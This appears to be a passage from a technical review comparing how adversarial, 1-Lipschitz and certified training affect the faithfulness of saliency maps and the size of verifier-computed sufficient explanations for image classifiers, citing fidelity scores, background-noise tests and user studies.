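Where the conditions hold, the gradient is faithful in the sense that it points straight at the nearest boundary, and the difference between gradient and boundary normal that Wang and colleagues tried to limit disappears. A faithful gradient doesn't show that the network uses sensible features. A linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1 also has one, whatever the weights are. The smallest change that turns photographs of ships into photographs of aeroplanes probably includes turning water into sky, in which case a faithful gradient would mark the background.

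### Fidelity scores

Serrurier and colleagues tested the maps on trained networks by replacing groups of pixels with noise or zeros and recording how far the score fell. Their fidelity measure is the correlation between this fall and the total importance the map assigns to those pixels. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps.

| Pictures | Noise, 1-Lipschitz | Noise, standard | Zeros, 1-Lipschitz | Zeros, standard |
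|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.246 | 0.034 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.325 | 0.082 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.049 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks' maps also changed less between similar pictures. On ImageNet, their accuracy was 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the standard network.

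These scores are better evidence of faithfulness than a match with an outline, because they depend on how the network itself reacts. But the correlations are low, and on cats and dogs the advantage is small. The networks differ in their loss, activation function and Lipschitz limit, so we can't tell which of these improved the maps. The table's comparison also didn't include an adversarially trained network.

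A map can also be faithful when the classifier is poor. The CelebA scores are for the label "moustache", for which the 1-Lipschitz network detected 86% of the moustaches but also wrongly labelled 24% of the faces without one. Only about 4% of the faces have a moustache, so roughly 87% of the network's positive predictions were wrong, compared with about a third of the standard network's.

### Agreement with human attention maps

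The ClickMe collection contains human importance maps for about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. According to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), participants highlight the regions they consider most informative for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these maps and their networks' gradients, then divided it by the average agreement between people. Their networks matched the human maps more closely than over 100 others did, including a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained specifically to match the maps.

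Adversarially trained networks also match the human maps well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the best match of the networks compared, accounting for about half of the variance in the maps. The match fell steeply among more accurate networks.

Serrurier and colleagues infer that their networks are less likely to rely on spurious correlations, meaning patterns that accompany a class without being part of the object, such as the water around a ship. This inference assumes that the gradient map shows everything the network uses. They also warn of confirmation bias when people judge explanations. Some of the agreement with the human maps may arise because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. A fixed blob at the centre of the frame would probably match those maps to some extent.

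### Noise on the object and on the background

A more direct way to test whether a network uses the background is to disturb the background. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected the RIVAL10 dataset for this purpose. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn outline of every object.

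They took networks that others had already trained, including standard ResNets and ResNets adversarially trained with Euclidean attacks, and fitted only a new final layer for the ten classes. They then added random noise either to the object or to the background of some 5,000 test pictures. The noise had seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and they drew it ten times for each picture and strength. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and a their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

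(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible between the two accuracies, given their average. For example, accuracies of 80% with background noise and 60% with object noise give a sensitivity of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. With 60% and 40%, the difference is the same but the sensitivity is 0.2, because the largest possible difference is 1. A negative value means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

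The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, much lower than the standard ResNets. The strength of the attack used in training made little difference. The ranking stayed nearly the same when the researchers fixed the total amount of noise, so that large regions did not receive more than small ones.

Noise can hide evidence, but it also adds texture that may push the network towards another class, so a network can be sensitive to background noise without using the background to recognise the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which adds no such texture. The adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, and fitting the final layer to grey-background pictures did not fully restore it. Grey backgrounds are also unfamiliar to the networks, but the two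 tests together make it likely that adversarially trained ResNets depend on the background more than standard ResNets do.

### Why covering the object is not enough

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues measured how much GradCAM heatmaps for the same networks overlapped with the objects' outlines. The average overlap was similar for all kinds of network, and the adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap by several measures. The heatmaps did not show the difference that the noise had revealed.

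Calling a map good because it covers the object is circular, because it assumes that the network uses the object, which the map was meant to test. Agreement with an outline supports faithfulness only if a separate test has shown that the network depends on the object. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) has an example of this circular reasoning. The explanation of a standard network's decision about a picture of a deer included some background, while that of an adversarially trained network did not, and the paper concludes that the second explanation is sharper and clearer. The comparison doesn't show whether the second network ignored the background or used it in a way the method failed to detect.

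GradCAM heatmaps are coarse, so finer maps might have shown the difference. But input gradients seem to point the other way. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of the gradient inside the object's rectangle rose with adversarial training, for a ResNet-50 with the same attack limit as one in the noise experiment. The two results need not conflict, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas the noise was strong. Bounding maps would have a similar limitation, because the average widths that Liu and colleagues certified on colour photographs of house numbers were at most 1.4% of the brightness range, while even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of about 12%.

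### When adversarial training favours the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation based on linear regression. The correct answer depends only on core features. Spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known, so ordinary training with enough data gives them no weight. Let σ be the typical size of the error without an attack, epsilon the attack's limit and c = √(2/π), about 0.8. The expected squared error under attack is then

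(1 − c²) × σ² + (c × σ + epsilon × S)²,

where S measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attack.

If a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value, the model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make nearly the same predictions.

| What the attack limits | S | Core feature only | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
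| Euclidean distance | length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 |
| Change to each feature | sum of the weights' sizes | 1 | 1 |

When the weight is split between two features, the first two kinds of attacker must spread a limited budget over both, so each change does less damage. Splitting has no benefit when each feature has its own limit, because the attacker can change both fully.

This changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect, and S falls to 0.33 even for the third kind of attack. Training against such attacks then favours the spurious feature because the permitted change is small relative to its values.

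The theory assumes unlimited data and spurious features that are separate from the core ones. The second assumption fits a background better than the colour of the object itself. To test the theory, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. Nine of the ten networks trained with Euclidean attacks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the standard networks did, but only five of the ten trained with per-pixel attacks did. In the most extreme ResNet-50, the relative drop in accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard one. In a second test, with land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, all ten Euclidean networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks were more sensitive to the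 background than the standard ones.

The result for per-pixel attacks is therefore mixed. In some wider networks, training against them even seemed to reduce the reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain. Liu and colleagues used per-pixel attacks, and their handwritten digits have no scenery behind them, so these findings don't show that their networks used spurious features.

Adversarial training may well remove sensitivity to useless patterns while increasing reliance on useful but spurious ones. This would explain why the findings differ from those of the experiments with BlockMNIST and the added letter "A", in which adversarially trained networks reacted less to the irrelevant part of the picture. The null block and the letter carried no information about the class, whereas the background of a real photograph often does. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that a spurious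 feature can even help a network resist attacks. When they tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red or green according to class, networks trained in the standard way had higher accuracy under attack the more reliably the tint matched the class. A more robust network therefore does not necessarily use more sensible features.

### Whether robust networks classify as people do

If robust networks used the same features as people, they should also agree with people about unusual pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using an image generator and all pairings of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, they produced 1,008 pictures that the two networks in a pair put into different classes with high confidence. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

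Each of the four networks agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed for it, while the majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average has to be 50%, however well they match people, because every answer agrees with exactly one of two networks. A single network could still score higher, and in a simulation, one that shared people's categories reached at least 85.5%. None of the four did better than the rest.

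A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs, because the search had selected pictures on which such networks disagree. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The experiment included no standard networks, but Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with a standard one.

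Robust networks may therefore be closer to people than standard ones but still differ from them considerably. Adversarial training restricts a network's decisions only near the training pictures, and the generated pictures could lie elsewhere. The closer match is doubtful for data other than images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points to research in which robust features did not correspond to patterns people perceive, and notes that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for such data.

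### Studies with users

Human ratings confirm that adversarially trained networks produce more legible maps. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps for 100 scans of each type, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the correct pathology). One of the adversarially trained networks had separate normalisation layers for ordinary and attacked pictures, which helped preserve its accuracy.

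| Scans | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Most of the earlier evidence about how readable the maps are rests on the researchers' own impressions, whereas these ratings came from radiologists. But the radiologists judged whether a map pointed to the disease, not whether the network had used that area.

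Asking people to predict what a network will do is a stricter test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such a test for individual units in nine networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the example pictures were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, participants did significantly better with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with a standard one. They did better still when the examples were real photographs, and the choice of network then made little difference. Adversarial training thus seems to improve the synthetic pictures more than it makes the units easier to understand. The study did not test explanations of whole decisions.

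Better maps may not help people work with a classifier. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants made predictions with the help of a model and saw accurate maps, random maps or maps from a model trained on spurious correlations. No kind of map significantly changed their accuracy, trust in the model or understanding of it.

No published study seems to have tested whether certified bounds help people predict or correct a network. An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) offers a suitable design. Participants studied a few pictures with a classifier's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, which contained no information about the classifier, and predicted less accurately than participants given no explanation. A study of bounding maps could use the network's average map as the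 control, as in the proposed DiffROAR comparison.

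## Explanations computed with a verifier

Attention maps and bounding maps both need a separate test to show that the marked pixels matter to the decision. Another line of research avoids this by defining an explanation as a set of features that guarantees the decision when held fixed, and a verifier has to prove the guarantee. But these explanations become shorter as a network becomes more robust, regardless of which features the network uses, so short explanations do not show that robust networks are more interpretable.

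### Sufficient explanations

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a sufficient explanation. For a given radius r, a set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever those features keep their current values and all the others move by at most r. The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and it is smallest if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features.

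A sufficient explanation corresponds to a certified box in which each fixed feature has width 0 and each free feature has width r. A smallest explanation corresponds to the box with the most features at width r, whereas the method of Liu and colleagues looks for the box with the largest product of widths. A sufficient explanation therefore shows only whether each feature is fixed or free, instead of giving it a graded width.

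For example, in the earlier linear classifier with weights 4, 1 and 0.1 and a margin of 1.2, freeing features can lower the margin by at most the radius times the sum of their weights. The features that stay fixed are a sufficient explanation if this reduction is less than 1.2. At a radius of 0.5, freeing the second and third features can lower the margin by at most 0.55, while freeing the first alone can lower it by 2. The first feature is therefore a sufficient explanation, and no other single feature is.

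### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a sufficient explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed, then frees them one at a time in some order, running the verifier after each. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds with this feature and all those freed earlier allowed to vary, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again, and it becomes part of the explanation. One pass gives a subset-minimal explanation if the verifier can always determine whether the decision holds, because a feature that could not be freed at its turn cannot be freed later, when more features vary.

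*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) works through an example with a small network trained on breast cancer data, using nine input features and a radius of 0.6. The verifier proves the decision with feature 1 free, then with features 1 and 2, and so on up to feature 5. When feature 6 also varies, the verifier finds an adversarial example, so feature 6 stays fixed. With feature 7 free instead, the verifier times out, so the algorithm has no proof that feature 7 is harmless and fixes it too. The verifier then proves that feature 8 is harmless and times out again on feature 9.

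The explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 has an adversarial example to justify including it. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore propose a second definition, the verifier-optimal explanation, which puts unresolved features into a separate group, the unknowns, and lets them vary in all later steps.

| Feature | Standard definition | Verifier-optimal definition |
|---|---|---|
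| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | fixed (adversarial example) | fixed (adversarial example) |
| 7 | fixed (timeout) | unknown |
| 8 | free | fixed (adversarial example) |
| 9 | fixed (timeout) | fixed (adversarial example) |

Feature 8 is irrelevant under one definition and decisive under the other, although the network, the input and the radius are the same.

The verifier's precision also affects the size of the explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers. On a handwritten-digit network with a radius of 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation had 180.6 pixels with a complete verifier and 330.8 with an incomplete one. Both sets guarantee the decision, but many pixels in the larger one are there only because the incomplete verifier could not prove that the decision holds when they vary.

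For each pixel it fixes, VeriX also returns the adversarial example that prevented the pixel from being freed. These examples help show why explanations for fully connected digit networks include many scattered background pixels. A white pixel in the wrong place could turn a "2" into a "0" or a "3", so the guarantee requires some black pixels to stay black. The scattered pixels make an explanation hard to read but don't weaken its guarantee.

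### Order and the smallest explanation

The result of the deletion algorithm depends on the order of the features. In the linear example with a radius of 0.25, freeing all three features could lower the score by 1.275, which is too much, so at least one has to stay fixed. If the algorithm begins with the first feature, the score can drop by 1.0 and the feature stays free. Freeing the second as well would increase the possible drop to 1.25, so the second stays fixed. The third can also be freed, because the first and third together lower the score by at most 1.025. The explanation is then the second feature alone, whereas the reverse order gives the first feature alone. Both explanations are as small as possible, but one of them leaves out the feature with the largest weight. The largest certified box has a similar problem when features can replace each other, but the deletion algorithm has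 it even in a linear classifier.

The order in which a method frees pixels can greatly change the explanation. VeriX first frees the pixels that least affect the network's confidence. With a random order, its average explanation for the digit network grew from 180.6 to 294.2 pixels. On a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban found that explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 287 with their own, for the same pictures and radius. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

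A smallest explanation would not depend on the order in which features are tested, except where several explanations tie. But Bassan and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, the number of verifier runs needed to find one grows exponentially with the number of features. For a subset-minimal explanation, the number of runs grows only linearly, so most methods compute that instead.

Several groups have made the search faster or less dependent on the order of the pixels. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) present VeriX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ frees pixels in batches and orders them by how much changing each one within the radius can lower the predicted class's certified score. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it where necessary.

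FAME uses the linear limits from a single verifier run to free many features at once. For each rival class, the limits give the predicted class's guaranteed lead and the most that freeing each feature could reduce it, much as in the linear example. The method frees the features with the smallest possible reductions first, as long as the total reduction stays within the lead over every rival. It then computes tighter limits for the remaining features and repeats. With VeriX+ as a final step, this reduced the average explanation for a fully connected digit network from 280 to 224 pixels. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, however, the average rose from 313 to 333.

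Bassan and colleagues change the network instead. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so each feature's effect on the score is independent of the others. The verifier computes how far each feature can lower the score within the radius, just precisely enough to rank the features. If any set of k features can be freed, so can the k least harmful ones. A binary search finds the largest such k, and the number of further verifier runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The remaining features form a smallest explanation.

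This guarantee is stronger than any available for ordinary networks, and the architecture provides it without robust training. Additivity is a severe restriction for images, though, because an additive model cannot compare two neighbouring pixels. Comparing them would make the effect of one depend on the other.

### Giving each fixed feature an interval

Fixing a feature at one exact value shows little about how much that value matters. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) therefore combine sufficient explanations with intervals. They start with a subset-minimal explanation, which fixes some features and lets the others take any value. They then widen the interval allowed for each fixed feature in turn, until any further widening would break the guarantee.

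Their example is a formula for student grades. The final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and the weighted average

0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework.

A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student scored 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The quiz and the project together are a sufficient explanation of the B. Widening their intervals in steps of 0.2 gives a more useful rule: if the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is a B whatever the other marks are. The exam has the largest weight in the average but does not appear in the rule. The project mark already secures the B, and the exam mark is at its maximum, so it cannot raise the grade to an A.

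An inflated explanation is again a certified box, with a graded interval for each feature in the explanation and no limit on the rest. Unlike the largest box, it does not share the margin equally. Suppose the three features of the linear classifier can each move by at most 2. The first two then form the smallest explanation, and freeing the third uses 0.2 of the margin, which leaves 1.0. If the method widens the first feature's interval first, that feature can move by almost 0.25 in the harmful direction and the second cannot move at all. If it starts with the second, that feature can move by almost 1.0 and the first cannot move. An equal split would give 0.125 and 0.5. The widths therefore depend on the order too, and a narrow interval may only mean that the method widened that feature late.

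Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine many decision trees, using 38 tabular datasets. It took about seven seconds per explanation on average. A forest compares each feature with a limited list of thresholds, so only a limited number of intervals need checking. A neural network has no such list, and each attempt to widen an interval would require another run of the verifier.

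### Why robustness empties the explanation

If a verifier has proved that a decision holds within radius r with every feature free to vary, no feature has to be fixed, so the smallest sufficient explanation at that radius is the empty set. More generally, if one network's decision is stable wherever another's is, every set of features that is sufficient for the second network is also sufficient for the first. By definition, then, the smallest explanation of the more robust decision is never longer.

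An empty explanation is correct, because no change within the radius affects the decision, but it doesn't show which features the decision depends on when larger changes are possible. Wu, Wu and Barrett therefore don't consider the empty set a valid explanation and recommend a larger radius.

But which features appear to matter then depends on the radius. The table shows this for the linear classifier, whose weights and margin are the same in every row.

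| Radius | Smallest sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | the empty set |
| 0.25 | feature 1, or feature 2 |
| 0.5 | feature 1 |
| 2 | features 1 and 2 |
| 15 | all three features |

The margin has a similar effect. If the same classifier has a margin of 6 for another picture, the explanation at a radius of 0.5 is empty, because freeing all three features can lower the margin by only 2.55. The classifier weighs the features as before, and only the picture's distance to the decision boundary is different.

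Wu, Wu and Barrett avoid an arbitrary choice of radius by combining explanations for many radii in one picture. For a handwritten "0", they computed explanations for radii from 100% of the brightness range down to 5% and coloured each pixel by the radius at which it became free. The outline of the "0" was visible in the result. At 1%, every pixel was free. Such a picture is graded like a bounding map, but it requires one full search per radius.

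### Standard and adversarially trained networks compared

VeriX+ directly compares the two kinds of training. Wu, Li and colleagues trained two small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, one in the standard way and one partly on pictures altered by PGD. Their accuracies on unaltered pictures were 93.76% and 92.85%. The researchers then computed explanations at a radius of 5% for ordinary pictures and for pictures altered by an attack on a third network. They sampled 300 pictures for each average but left out the fully robust ones, whose explanations are empty.

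| Pictures | Pixels, standard | Fully robust | Pixels, adversarial | Fully robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | 177.2 | 4% | 128.2 | 52.3% |
| Ordinary, misclassified | 398.9 | 0.3% | 311.1 | 2% |
| Attacked, classified correctly | 466.3 | 0% | 298.6 | 6.7% |
| Attacked, misclassified | 562.1 | 0% | 536.4 | 0.3% |

The adversarially trained network has shorter explanations in every row. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that it has learned which pixels contain the key information and needs to use fewer pixels. Liu and colleagues drew a similar inference from wide intervals.

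But the shorter explanations could follow from robustness alone. More than half of the adversarially trained network's correct decisions on ordinary pictures were fully robust, so their explanations were empty, and the average leaves them out. If we count the empty explanations as zero pixels, the averages in the first row become about 170 and 61. The gap widens, as we would expect if explanation length mostly reflects how far a picture is from the decision boundary.

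Other results in the same study support this reading. In both networks, misclassified pictures had much longer explanations than correctly classified ones. When the researchers gave a digit network photographs and traffic signs, explanation length separated these pictures from real digits better than the network's confidence did. Length is therefore useful for flagging doubtful decisions, but that is different from showing that a network relies on sensible features.

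A fairer comparison would set the radius separately for each picture, for example at twice the picture's largest uniform width. For a linear classifier, the margin then cancels out, and the smallest explanation is the smallest set of features that holds more than half of the total weight. This set is small only if the weight is concentrated on a few features, which is what relying on fewer features should mean. In deeper networks the margin would not cancel exactly, but a robust network would lose its most obvious advantage in this comparison.

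Explanations can also be short without robust training. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used a digit network with the same layer sizes as Wu, Li and colleagues' network, trained in the standard way with an L1 penalty on the weights. With the pixel order from VeriX+, its explanations averaged 72 pixels at a radius of 10%. The standard network of Wu, Li and colleagues needed about 180 pixels at half that radius. The penalty probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may also come from fully robust pictures, which would lower the average if included, and which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban do not mention leaving out.

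### Explanations of certifiably trained networks

The largest networks in the study by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban are certifiably trained. CNN-7 has seven layers and about 230,000 ReLUs, and CNN-3 has three layers and about 25,000. The standard networks have at most 100 ReLUs. The researchers trained the digit versions for changes of up to 0.2 and explained them at a radius of 0.25. At 0.2, many of the explanations would probably have been empty, because the training aimed to guarantee that changes of that size would not alter the prediction. The researchers trained the two CIFAR-10 networks for changes of up to 2/255 and explained them at radii of 8/255 and 16/255.

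The table gives averages for their program, FaVeX, which reuses results from earlier steps of the search. The verifier could spend up to 60 seconds on a single pixel.

| Network and number of pictures | Definition | Pixels in explanation | With an adversarial example | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST (10) | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 45 minutes |
| CNN-3, MNIST (10) | verifier-optimal | 254.7 | 160.3 | 10 minutes |
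| CNN-7, MNIST (3) | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 4.0 hours |
| CNN-7, MNIST (3) | verifier-optimal | 456.7 | 207.3 | 74 minutes |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 (10) | standard | 461.0 | 0 | 2.5 hours |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 (10) | verifier-optimal | 462.1 | 210.4 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 (3) | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 (3) | verifier-optimal | 733.3 | 467.0 | 109 minutes |

For CNN-7, the standard explanation of a digit contains 452 of the picture's 784 pixels (58%). The verifier found no adversarial example for any of them, so each one is in the explanation because the verifier timed out. The count is therefore an upper limit that depends on the verifier's speed, and some of these pixels may not matter.

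Explanations are faster to compute under the new definition because adversarial examples are easier to find. Under the standard definition, the algorithm adds each pixel to a group that the verifier has already proved harmless, and the search for an adversarial example usually runs until the time limit. The new definition also lets the unknown pixels vary, which makes the search region larger, and the search often succeeds quickly.

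This also weakens what an adversarial example shows about a single pixel. For CNN-7 on MNIST, about 327 pixels are free and 249 are unknown, so an adversarial example for one further pixel may change some 578 pixels. The verifier has not proved that the decision is safe when only the free and unknown pixels vary. If changing those pixels alone can already produce an adversarial example, that example also counts for the added pixel, even if the added pixel has no influence. FaVeX reduces this risk in practice, because part of its search starts from the most dangerous picture found so far and changes only the new pixel. But the definition doesn't require this, and which pixels are marked depends on how well the search works. With the same definition and three digits, a plain pixel-by-pixel search marked 142 pixels instead of 207.

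De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show a digit for which the marked pixels suggest an understandable change into another digit, while the full explanation is too large to be meaningful. This is evidence that their definition can make an explanation easier to read, but not that robust training does, because they did not explain standard networks of the same design. The order of the pixels also affects the size of the explanations for these networks. Four orders gave CNN-7 explanations of between 429 and 552 pixels for the same three digits.

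For now, certified training mainly helps such explanations scale to larger networks. It makes proofs easier, so a verifier can free some pixels even in a network with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. These easier proofs would distort a comparison with standard networks of the same size, because the verifier would time out more often on the standard networks and leave more pixels in their explanations. A fair test would need networks small enough for a complete verifier, with the same architecture, pixel order and relative radius for each kind of training. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban leave the effect of training methods on explanations to future work, and Wu, Li and colleagues also leave to future work whether people find verified explanations useful.
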